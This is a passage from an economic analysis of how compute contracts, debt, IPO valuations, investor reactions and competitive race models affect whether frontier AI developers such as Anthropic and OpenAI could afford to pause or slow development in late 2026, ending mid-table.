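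SpaceX can also use the clause. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. Musk replied that SpaceX also faced a risk, since it would earn less if compute became cheap, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). A higher price would matter little to a developer planning to pause, because it would no longer need the chips. But a developer that intends to keep growing may prefer a longer contract, which would make a later pause more expensive.

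### The 12-month pause with fixed contracts

Suppose the company in the earlier example can avoid only 20% of its $30 billion in development spending. It saves $6 billion by pausing and still pays the other $24 billion.

| | No pause | Pause alone | Pause with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after serving customers, 12 months | $50.1 billion | $26.2 billion | $36.0 billion |
| Development spending, 12 months | $30.0 billion | $24.0 billion | $24.0 billion |
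| Cash gained over the year | $20.1 billion | $2.2 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Compared with no pause | | −$17.9 billion | −$8.1 billion |

The pause now leaves the company worse off that year whether or not its rivals join, though it still takes in more cash than it spends. If it paused alone, it would have to avoid about 80% of its development spending to do as well as it would have without pausing.

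Anthropic might be able to avoid more than 20%, because a company can cancel one supplier's chips and move the work to another's. In the third quarter, $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill was for capacity under short-term commitments. The remaining $4.9 billion was about twice what it spent on serving customers in the whole first half of the year, so its long-term capacity would probably be enough for its customers if it stopped training. It could then end the SpaceX agreements. Doing so at the first opportunity would save $22 billion to $28 billion in 2027, depending on how the monthly price divides between the two agreements.

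None of that saving would arrive before April. The 20% assumption is therefore more realistic for a sudden pause, such as one after an alarming test result, than for one planned months ahead.

### What else the chips could do

Chips reserved for training can also run finished models, so some of the remaining $24 billion that the example treats as wasted could still be useful. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to move work between several kinds of chip at different cloud companies. A developer that has been turning customers away or slowing their service for lack of capacity could use its training chips to serve them during a pause.

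If all $24 billion went on compute, the company that paused alone would need to earn about 75 cents per dollar of compute to match the cash it would have had without a pause, while the company that paused with its rivals would need about 34 cents. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, including chips used for training as well as those serving customers. But that average reflects existing demand. Extra chips would earn as much only if there were enough extra customers, and a company that pauses alone is likely to be losing customers.

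The evidence from late 2026 points mostly to a shortage of compute. The strongest sign is that Anthropic bought so much short-term capacity despite its higher price. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for compute, and Musk says Google wants more (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Musk also said that SpaceX was getting $50 billion of annual revenue from a $35 billion investment, which would be possible only if customers were paying very high rents. But Musk sells compute, so he has an interest in making it sound scarce.

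The supply of compute could tighten further. 凤凰网 reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned to halt approvals of new data centres, and that Deutsche Bank analysts warned of delays to SpaceX's construction there. The main sign of a surplus is that OpenAI's sales in November were about 20% below its plans. OpenAI had presumably ordered compute for the sales it expected, so it may have had some to spare.

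During a chip shortage, a company that pauses alone loses less money because it can rent its unused chips to other developers, if its contracts allow subletting. A coordinated pause might end the shortage. Several developers would stop training and try to rent out similar capacity at the same time, which would lower its price. Each company would need less income from its chips, but that income would be harder to earn.

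A developer could instead use the chips for safety research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying how they work. When it has more chips than its customers need, this research costs almost nothing extra because the company has to pay for the compute anyway. During a shortage, the research uses chips that could otherwise earn revenue.

### How debt changes what owners want

Debt adds further fixed payments and can make a company's owners more willing to take risks. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained why in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), a classic paper on conflicts between owners, managers and lenders. Shareholders keep whatever remains after the company repays its lenders, but they can lose no more than the value of their shares. They therefore receive most of the gains from a risky decision, while the lenders bear part of the losses.

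Suppose a developer owes $100 billion and must decide whether to release a model now or test it for longer. If it tests for longer, the company will certainly be worth $110 billion. If it releases the model now, there is an even chance that the company will be worth $180 billion or, after a serious failure, $20 billion.

| | Company's value | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for longer | $110 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
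| Release now, success | $180 billion | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| Release now, failure | $20 billion | $20 billion | nothing |
| Release now, average | $100 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion |

Releasing now lowers the company's average value by $10 billion but raises the owners' average share from $10 billion to $40 billion, at the lenders' expense. If the company owed only $20 billion, the owners would prefer to wait, because they would receive $90 billion by waiting and an average of $80 billion by releasing now.

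Lenders know this, and they protect themselves by charging more interest, demanding collateral or limiting what the borrower may do. But their caution is about repayment rather than safety, so a bank that has financed a data centre wants the tenant to keep paying rent and may regard a long pause as the reckless choice.

This theory applied only weakly to Anthropic in late 2026, because the company had far more cash than it needed for the coming year's commitments. But a take-or-pay contract resembles debt, because the company owes a fixed amount whatever its sales. If Anthropic's revenue stalled in 2028, with payments averaging $117 billion a year, its owners could be in much the same position as the owners in the example. They would then have more reason to rush out a model that might rescue the company.

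Other companies do much of the borrowing. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A new company would borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic would owe rent, and the new company would owe the debt. The chip designer Broadcom would guarantee part of the chips' later value to the lenders who are repaid first. If Anthropic stopped paying, investors in the riskiest notes would normally lose money first, and Broadcom might have to cover some of the remaining loss.

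### Suppliers that lend to their customers

Broadcom also sells chips for Anthropic's data centres, so its guarantee helps finance its own sales. This is an example of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Forlini puts the potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure in 2026 at $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic, buy access to its models and compete with it.

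Amazon's arrangement ties money to growth most closely. Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit line that opens in stages as Amazon delivers compute. If Anthropic asked Amazon to postpone deliveries during a slowdown, it might also have to wait longer for the credit.

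These ties could make suppliers more patient. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so it would hurt its own investment if it enforced the contract so strictly that Anthropic failed. It may prefer to let Anthropic pay later or to find another buyer for the capacity. But Amazon also has shareholders to consider. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment is about 19% of the future business that customers have contracted for with Amazon's cloud division, and a long pause would put some of that income in doubt.

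Smaller suppliers are less able to wait, and Anthropic warns in its amended S-1 that some of them depend on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose only substantial revenue came from AI data centres. SpaceX competes with those companies, so his view isn't neutral. If he is right, some suppliers will fail to meet the conditions in their contracts. Anthropic would then owe less, but it would also have less compute and depend more on SpaceX.

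Because so many companies finance one another, a pause by a large developer could also hurt other companies financially. Suppliers would expect less income, lenders would worry about the data centres they had financed, and other developers would find it harder to raise money, even if they had not slowed down. A government considering a mandated pause would have to weigh these effects. Waiting would not avoid them, because each new data centre built with borrowed money adds to the cost of a later pause.

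## Investors, valuations and the decision to sell shares to the public

Lenders and suppliers mainly want a developer to keep paying its bills. Shareholders need more, because they bought their shares at a price that assumes the company will grow many times larger. A slowdown can therefore cost shareholders far more than the company loses in any one year.

### Why most of the value lies in the future

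Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). This valuation appears to be "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to staff. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower valuation despite a higher share price, probably because it counts only existing shares.

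The $1.5 trillion valuation was about 40 times Anthropic's sales over the previous 12 months, according to CP24's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). Because sales had grown so quickly, it was only 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. By early December, a higher share price had raised that second multiple to about 32.

Present profits could not justify a price of $1.5 trillion, most of which depends on growth that has not happened yet. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion for ever and the company kept 30% of it as profit, well above its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, shareholders would earn about $20 billion a year. Investors value that income using a discount rate, the annual return they require for waiting and taking risks. At a rate of 15%, $115 next year is worth $100 today, and the shareholders'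 income is worth $136 billion, or 9% of the price. Even at 8%, which would be low for such a risky business, it is worth only 17% of the price.

### What a delay costs shareholders

If all of a company's future profits arrive *t* years late, and the discount rate is *r*, its value falls from *V* to *V* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. At a 15% discount rate, a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose 13% of its value, or about $196 billion, from a one-year delay and 24% from a two-year delay.

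| Delay | Loss at 10% | Loss at 15% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $16 billion | $24 billion | $31 billion |
| One year | $136 billion | $196 billion | $250 billion |
| Two years | $260 billion | $366 billion | $458 billion |

In the earlier example of a 12-month pause with rivals, the company finished the year $16 billion richer if it could cancel all its development spending, and $8 billion poorer if it could cancel only a fifth. Both amounts are small compared with $196 billion. The example company only roughly resembled Anthropic, but the gap is large enough to show why a finance director and a shareholder could disagree about the same pause.

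The formula fits a coordinated slowdown best, because it assumes that profits are delayed but not reduced. If a company paused alone for a year and also lost a fifth of its later profits to rivals, its value would fall by 30%, or $457 billion. Fixed contracts add to the loss, since the company must still pay for compute on schedule. But a delay doesn't reduce the value of cash the company already has. Cash made up about a sixth of Anthropic's value after the IPO, and excluding it lowers the cost of a one-year delay to about $163 billion.

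Waiting can also protect shareholders. If releasing a model now carried some chance of destroying the company, and a year's delay would remove that risk completely, shareholders would be better off waiting whenever the chance exceeded 13%. For a six-week delay, the threshold is 1.6%, so a short delay for testing is much easier to defend to investors than a long pause.

Some people inside these companies think the danger is about that large. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. But a delay by one company would remove only part of that risk, and a share price barely reflects harm to people who don't own the shares.

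### The level of revenue and its growth

High revenue pays a company's bills and makes it less dependent on new investors. Fast growth raises the share price, which then reflects an expectation of more growth. A slowdown leaves most current revenue in place at first, but it may lead investors to expect less growth.

A standard formula shows how sensitive share prices are to expected growth. If a company's cash flow next year is *C* and grows at a constant rate *g* for ever, and investors require a return of *r*, the company is worth *C* / (*r* − *g*). With *C* at $10 billion, *r* at 15% and *g* at 10%, that is $200 billion. If investors lower their estimate of growth to 9%, the value falls 17% to $167 billion, even though next year's cash flow is the same. Shareholders would lose less from a year's delay. The formula is too simple for a company whose sales rose 47% in a quarter, since nothing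 can grow at such a rate for ever. But it does suggest that whether investors see a slowdown as a delay or as a permanent loss of growth matters at least as much as its length.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had record revenue in the third quarter, about 45% above the previous quarter. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected valuation nevertheless fell by about 4% on the news. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is $60 billion, more than three times the quarter's revenue. Prediction markets are a rough guide to what large investors think. Mowshowitz believed the fall would have been larger if traders had not already known that Anthropic was having a difficult quarter.

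Anthropic is close to independent of investors for now, because it has enough cash to delay a model through most of 2027 without raising more. Before the IPO it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The offering raised more than first announced because the banks used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion from the public sale, plus about $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. Together with its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, that makes almost $250 billion before fees, or about three and a half times the compute commitments due in the following year.

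OpenAI has less freedom than Anthropic. Its reserve would carry it through a delay, but its losses are far larger and its sales have stalled, so it will need investors again sooner.

A lower valuation would not by itself stop OpenAI from raising money. Suppose investors value the company at $1 trillion and it needs to raise $45 billion, its expected cash burn for 2026. It would have to sell new shares equal to 4.3% of the company after the sale. If a two-year delay cut its value by 24%, it would have to sell 5.6%. Existing shareholders would dislike giving up the larger stake, but OpenAI would still get the money. The greater danger is that investors lose confidence and refuse to buy at any reasonable price, which can happen much more suddenly.

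High revenue therefore makes slowing down easier, provided that it covers most of a company's costs. Revenue growth makes slowing down harder through its effect on the share price, especially when the company expects to sell more shares soon.

### OpenAI's decision to wait

Sam Altman confirmed in an interview on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety". He wanted time to work out what safety and alignment would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he was happy to do this "as a private company".

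OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay for months, for other reasons. In June, the *New York Times* reported that the company was likely to move its IPO from 2026 to 2027. A leading consideration was SpaceX's IPO, after which the shares had jumped and then fallen quickly. Markets were unsettled, and Ma notes that they still were in September, when renewed fighting in Iran had raised oil prices and inflation forecasts.

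Both explanations could be true, and Altman may have meant what he said. But a company that already expects to wait loses little by also citing safety, so the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI put caution ahead of money. Altman also named no safety condition that OpenAI had to meet before listing. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that by November OpenAI planned to go public in 2027 and Altman was saying that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

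Altman's better argument concerned control. OpenAI has a non-profit parent, and Altman said the company had put up with this complicated structure so it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Staying private helps with this in some ways, because a private company has no daily share price and need not explain a weak quarter to the public. Albergotti (2026), in *The real reason not to IPO*, recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic were once essentially research laboratories, without pressure from revenue models or Wall Street analysts.

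OpenAI still faces that pressure after postponing its IPO. Its investors paid for growth, and it must keep persuading them to invest more while it loses money. A private company with large losses may have to please investors more often than a public one with $250 billion in the bank.

### Anthropic's decision to list

On the day of Altman's interview, Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz and Phifer thought Altman's decision put Amodei under pressure to say what Anthropic would do. Anthropic had already filed confidentially for an IPO in June, and it went ahead and published its S-1 on 26 October.

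Randall reported in September that Anthropic was considering raising up to $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. It eventually set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), strong demand then pushed the price to $83, valuing the company about 55% higher than its private funding round in May. So Anthropic sold the largest share offering on record two months after its chief executive had publicly asked for slower progress. The final valuation was still well below $2 trillion, but slower third-quarter growth and a falling stock market could account for the difference, so the shortfall is weak evidence about the effect of Amodei's essay.

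| Date, 2026 | Share price | |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offer price |
| 19 November | $97.17 | Close of the first day, after opening at $111.50 |
| 24 November | $81.91 | First close below the offer price |
| 27 November | about $91.90 | Last close before Anthropic announced a training delay |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Close on the day of the announcement |
| 3 December | about $121 | After a record high of $123.18 |

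The first-day price is from Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). The shares lost their early gains within days, and *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) records a low of $75.61 on 24 November. CP24 links the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares and to worries about high AI valuations and the cost of data centres. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) lists the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush among the analysts who stayed positive. Shares often fall below the offer price after a large IPO. Facebook's did so on the second day of trading in 2012, and SpaceX's did after about a month.

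Fiona Cincotta, a StoneX analyst quoted by CP24, said that a slower build-out of data centres would slow Anthropic's model development, which would reduce its future revenue and then its valuation. A deliberate slowdown would lower the share price in the same way, even if current customers noticed nothing.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as presenting recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan. The company told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve this. Shareholders who bought on that basis could reasonably feel misled if Anthropic later slowed this work for long, although the company also told them it has a public mission besides profit.

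Shareholders would have few ways to force a change. They can sell to someone else, but they cannot make Anthropic return the money it received from them, and its founders keep most of the control. A falling share price would still matter to Anthropic because it pays staff partly in shares and may want to sell more of them before its largest compute bills start arriving in late 2027. Insiders also have a direct interest in the price. Anthropic let some employees sell part of their holdings from the first day and tied permission for later sales to its earnings announcements, so many of them will watch those results closely. Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, each sold shares worth about $280 million to the banks running the IPO.

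The buyers in the $26 billion private sale have even more reason to want growth. They were the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Nvidia, an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, and Google and Microsoft. Most of them sell chips or compute to AI developers, so a slowdown could reduce both their own sales and the value of their Anthropic shares. Their new shares are only a little over 2% of the company, so their influence comes much more from Anthropic's dependence on their products.

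On balance, the IPO probably made a slowdown easier in 2027 and harder later. Anthropic received the cash at once and never has to repay it. Pressure from new shareholders will grow if the company spends that cash and has to sell shares again.

### How investors and customers reacted to calls for a slowdown

AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay and Altman's interview. Randall reports that investors feared an industry-wide slowdown would hurt companies across the sector and hold back adoption, but does not say how far shares fell. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private then, so neither had a daily share price that could show how investors reacted.

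Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would mind much. He thought they would object if companies really meant to stop using more compute and training new models, but said "that's not what they're saying". Investors could compare the essay with Anthropic's compute commitments, which by Randall's account came to $517 billion in the 11 months to August. If investors expected the spending to continue whatever Amodei wrote, a mild reaction shows that they did not believe in a slowdown, not that they would accept one.

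A better test came on 30 November, when Anthropic slowed its own development at its own expense. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and introduced a 14-day wait before using its newest model to help develop the next one. Amodei also proposed laws that would slow every frontier developer. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, adding about $190 billion to its market value.

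This gain is almost as large as the loss the formula gives for a year's delay, but it does not show that investors valued caution at $190 billion. The shares had already recovered by about 12% between 24 and 27 November, and people were still buying after the fall below the offer price. Technology shares generally rose on the 30th, with Alphabet up 7.4% and Micron up 6.7%. On the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which was impressive evidence of its models' abilities. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026), written before the close of trading, also warns that the timing does not show that Amodei's proposal caused the rise.

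The formula predicts that a six-week delay would cost only about 1.6% of the company's value, a change too small to detect in a share price that had moved by more than 10% several times in its first two weeks. But investors did not rush to sell when a developer announced a real delay less than two weeks after its IPO. They may have thought that the delay was short, that it would make a costly accident less likely, or that new laws would hold back rivals too. None of these reasons would apply to a long pause by Anthropic alone.

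There is less evidence about customers. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' pledges worried some startups. Such customers often design products around abilities they expect the next model to have, so a slower schedule could disrupt their plans while barely affecting a bank or a hospital that uses an existing model. Worried customers may keep buying, however, and Anthropic's large contracts with cloud companies would stay the same even if they bought less.

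GPT-6.2's poor reception is a more likely cause of OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn than customers reacting to the calls for a slowdown. One company's flat revenue also doesn't show that spending on AI was flat everywhere, since customers may have moved to competitors. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

Investors were still worried about demand. The Nasdaq fell 3.8% in November, its worst November since 2008, and 정 lists doubts about the profitability of AI investment among the causes. In such a market, a developer that needs money has a stronger reason to show that its next model is on schedule than one with enough cash to tolerate a lower share price for a while.

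### Developers with little or no AI revenue

If revenue were the main reason for racing, developers without revenue should be noticeably more patient. Safe Superintelligence is the closest thing to a test of this. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two partners in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, without selling other products first. The founders said this plan would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure, but they also said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

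By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion and investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product to sell. It could therefore delay a release without losing sales or disappointing customers. But its investors still expected a large return eventually, so it was free of pressure to earn revenue only in the short term. It also had a far smaller budget than OpenAI, which spent $34 billion in 2025 alone. A company without sales may want to move as fast as its competitors but lack the money to do so.

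AI developers owned by rich companies don't have that limit. Meta earned little from its models directly, yet it spent about $72 billion on long-lived assets in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that year that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building superintelligence too slowly would be a greater risk. Meta's advertising business could have paid for a long delay, but the company used the money to speed up development because Zuckerberg feared missing a technology that might transform the whole company.

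The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early work. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that American restrictions on exports of advanced chips were its problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek made its main models free to download. It had little AI revenue to defend at the time, but there is no sign that this made it more willing to slow down.

The industry's history also suggests that revenue did not start the spending. The cost of the largest training runs began rising about 2.4-fold a year in 2016, long before anyone sold a popular chatbot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Altman later said the model had cost more than $100 million. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $28 million. Researchers' ambitions, hopes of future profit and fear that someone else would succeed first were enough to start the spending.

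OpenAI and Anthropic could not have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars on ambition alone. Rapid sales growth helped convince suppliers and investors that the bills would be paid. Revenue seems to explain much of the scale of the race among independent developers, but much less of their wish to take part.

The leaders' public positions don't vary with how their companies are funded either. Amodei and Altman, whose companies depend on selling AI, called for slower development in September, and so did Musk, whose xAI can draw on SpaceX's other businesses. This comparison cannot separate the effect of revenue from that of competition, because every developer without AI revenue has had to compete with others that were already moving fast.

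## Competition: why a pause alone costs more than a pause together

A developer considering a slowdown has to account for what its rivals will do in the meantime. In the earlier example of a 12-month pause, the company gave up about $24 billion of margin by pausing alone but only $14 billion by pausing with its rivals. Competition also changes the effect of revenue. High earnings can make a company more willing to wait if it has no close rival, but if a rival is close, they increase what it could lose by waiting.

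### How a rival reverses the effect of revenue

Kenneth Arrow's *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outsider would. The outsider gains all the profit from the new product, while the monopolist gains only the increase over the existing profit that the new product replaces. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. Twenty years later, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption and found that a monopolist facing a challenger can have more reason to invent than the challenger does. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* (Gilbert, 2006) explains both results, and a simple example shows how they fit together.

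| | Incumbent's yearly profit | Rival's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches the next product | $10 billion | nothing |
| The incumbent launches it | $14 billion | nothing |
| The rival launches it | $3 billion | $6 billion |

With no rival, the incumbent gains $4 billion by innovating. If a rival is certain to launch the product unless the incumbent does, the incumbent earns $14 billion by launching and $3 billion otherwise, so it has $11 billion at stake. The rival has only $6 billion at stake. The incumbent has more to lose because a single seller earns more ($14 billion) than two competing sellers earn between them ($9 billion), so it would be willing to spend more to win. Its present profit of $10 billion no longer affects the decision, since it will lose that profit either way.

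Real cases usually fall between these extremes. If the rival has a probability *p* of launching the product while the incumbent waits, the incumbent gains 4 + 7*p* billion dollars by going first. This exceeds the rival's gain of $6 billion once *p* is above about 29%. Present revenue therefore weakens the motive to race only where no rival is close. Growth across the whole market would not make the incumbent more willing to wait. If every profit in the table doubled, its gain from going first would also double, to $8 billion without a rival and $22 billion with one.

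Arrow wrote that a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can end with their own inventions, should count as closer to competition. AI developers' leads seem to be temporary in this way. Users preferred OpenAI's Astra to several of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI's next model disappointed them that autumn.

The numbers are only a rough guide because Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the company that spends the most is sure to win, that a patent protects the winner completely, and that there is no other way into the market. Several AI developers can release similar models within months of one another, so no winner can count on keeping the full $14 billion. Jennifer Reinganum also objected in 1983 that spending more on research improves a company's chances but does not guarantee success. An incumbent that keeps earning until somebody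 succeeds can then be in less of a hurry than a challenger with no such earnings to lose.

### Cutting safety to win

A company can also try to get ahead by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a level of capability by chance and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' safety levels don't affect these odds.

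Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, except that it lies between 0 and *μ*. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *s* is the safety level that all the teams have chosen and *e* is the hostility between them. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. These effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and greater hostility lower safety, while a wider range of capability raises it,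 because lowering safety then has less effect on who wins.

With *μ* set to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

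The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more, because a team that learns it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will take risks to stay in front. At both levels of hostility, the risk is higher with five teams than with two. This can reverse when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one that cut corners.

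Hostility has a commercial equivalent, although the prize in this model is not money. It is the share of a company's winning profit that the company would lose if its rival won instead. The incumbent in the earlier example would earn $14 billion if it won and $3 billion if its rival did, so its *e* is 11/14, or about 0.8. The rival would earn nothing if it lost, so its *e* is 1. Owning shares in a rival, as Google does in Anthropic, lowers a company's *e*. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing hostility through joint projects and mergers.

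The model probably exaggerates the danger for AI companies because it has only one race with one winner. AI developers have released dozens of AI models, and the losers of one round have kept selling. Repeated rounds also let companies watch each other and respond, which the teams in the model cannot do.

### What one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal developers in the period between the arrival of AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. Working faster brings its profits forward and raises its chance of winning a commercial prize, which is 33% when all three are level and 55% for a developer one year ahead of both rivals. It also increases the risk of a catastrophe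 that would wipe out all three companies.

| | Compute spent on capability | Length of this stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows, and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | | 57% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one company slows almost to a halt, the risk falls only 27% as much as it would if a common rule bound every company. Its rivals also slow down somewhat, because there is less competition for the prize, but they still use about a third of their compute on capability.

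The companies race because finishing a month earlier raises a company's expected payoff by 0.25% from receiving profits sooner and another 2.5% from better odds of winning. A company therefore delays only if waiting a month lowers the accumulated risk by at least 2.75 percentage points. Its own research causes a third of that risk, so its delay meets this threshold only when a month's delay by all three companies would lower the risk by about 8.3 points. If a common rule delays all three, nobody gets ahead, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough to justify a month's delay.

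Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and set the model's parameters so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability, so the results are not evidence that real companies face these risks or would race this fast. When the starting risk is 25%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the contest for the prize explains less than half of the difference on average. The model also leaves out income from customers. A real developer could earn money by moving chips from research to serving customers, which gives it a reason to slow down that Gan's companies lack.

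### When profit-seeking companies can slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, include in their model the profits that companies earn during development. At every moment, two companies choose how fast to develop, and each can see the other's progress. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

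Suppose that a company racing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 30%, and that safety research can keep up with half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow at 10% a year. If both slow to half speed, their profits grow at 5%. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, which is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below 5% a year. But a company that slows to half speed alone gives up half of its own 40%, or 20 points. If its rival always races, it will slow down only if the risk is above 20% a year.

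| Yearly risk of disaster when ahead of safety research | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 20% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Only pacing |

The general thresholds are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is the gain from a company's own progress, *β* is the loss from its rival's, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. These thresholds apply when the risk doesn't depend on how far the companies are ahead of safety research. If competition were fiercer, with *α* at 80% and *β* at 70%, the lower threshold would still be 5% but the upper one would rise to 40%. The companies could then keep racing at a yearly risk of 30%, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

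These formulas also help separate the effect of high revenue from that of growth. Multiplying both companies' profits by ten changes neither threshold, because they would also lose ten times as much in a disaster. The same is true of Gan's model. The incentive to race depends instead on how closely profits are tied to better models. A developer whose sales grow because new customers are adopting its existing products has less reason to race than one whose sales grow only when it improves its models.

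In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing harms this research because it leaves less time to study AI systems at each level of capability. If so, the model underestimates the danger of racing. Fudenberg and Koh also note that slowing down would be easier if companies cared about harm to other people as well as their own lost profits.

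### A bargain between two companies

In the middle range of risk, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The table below shows what companies A and B would each be worth after allowing for the chance of disaster, with A's value listed first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| A continues | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

Both companies do best if both pause. If A is sure that B will pause, A prefers to pause too, because it gets 10 instead of 8. But if A expects B to continue, pausing gets it 2 instead of 5. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 2 + 8*p* on average and continuing is worth 5 + 3*p*. A will therefore pause only if it is more than 60% confident that B will.

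This is known as an assurance game, in which both sides will stop if each trusts the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, because each side does better by continuing even when it is certain that the other will stop. Getting both to stop then takes penalties, payments or repeated dealings that remove the advantage of cheating.

| Change | Effect on the table | Confidence A needs |
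|---|---|---|
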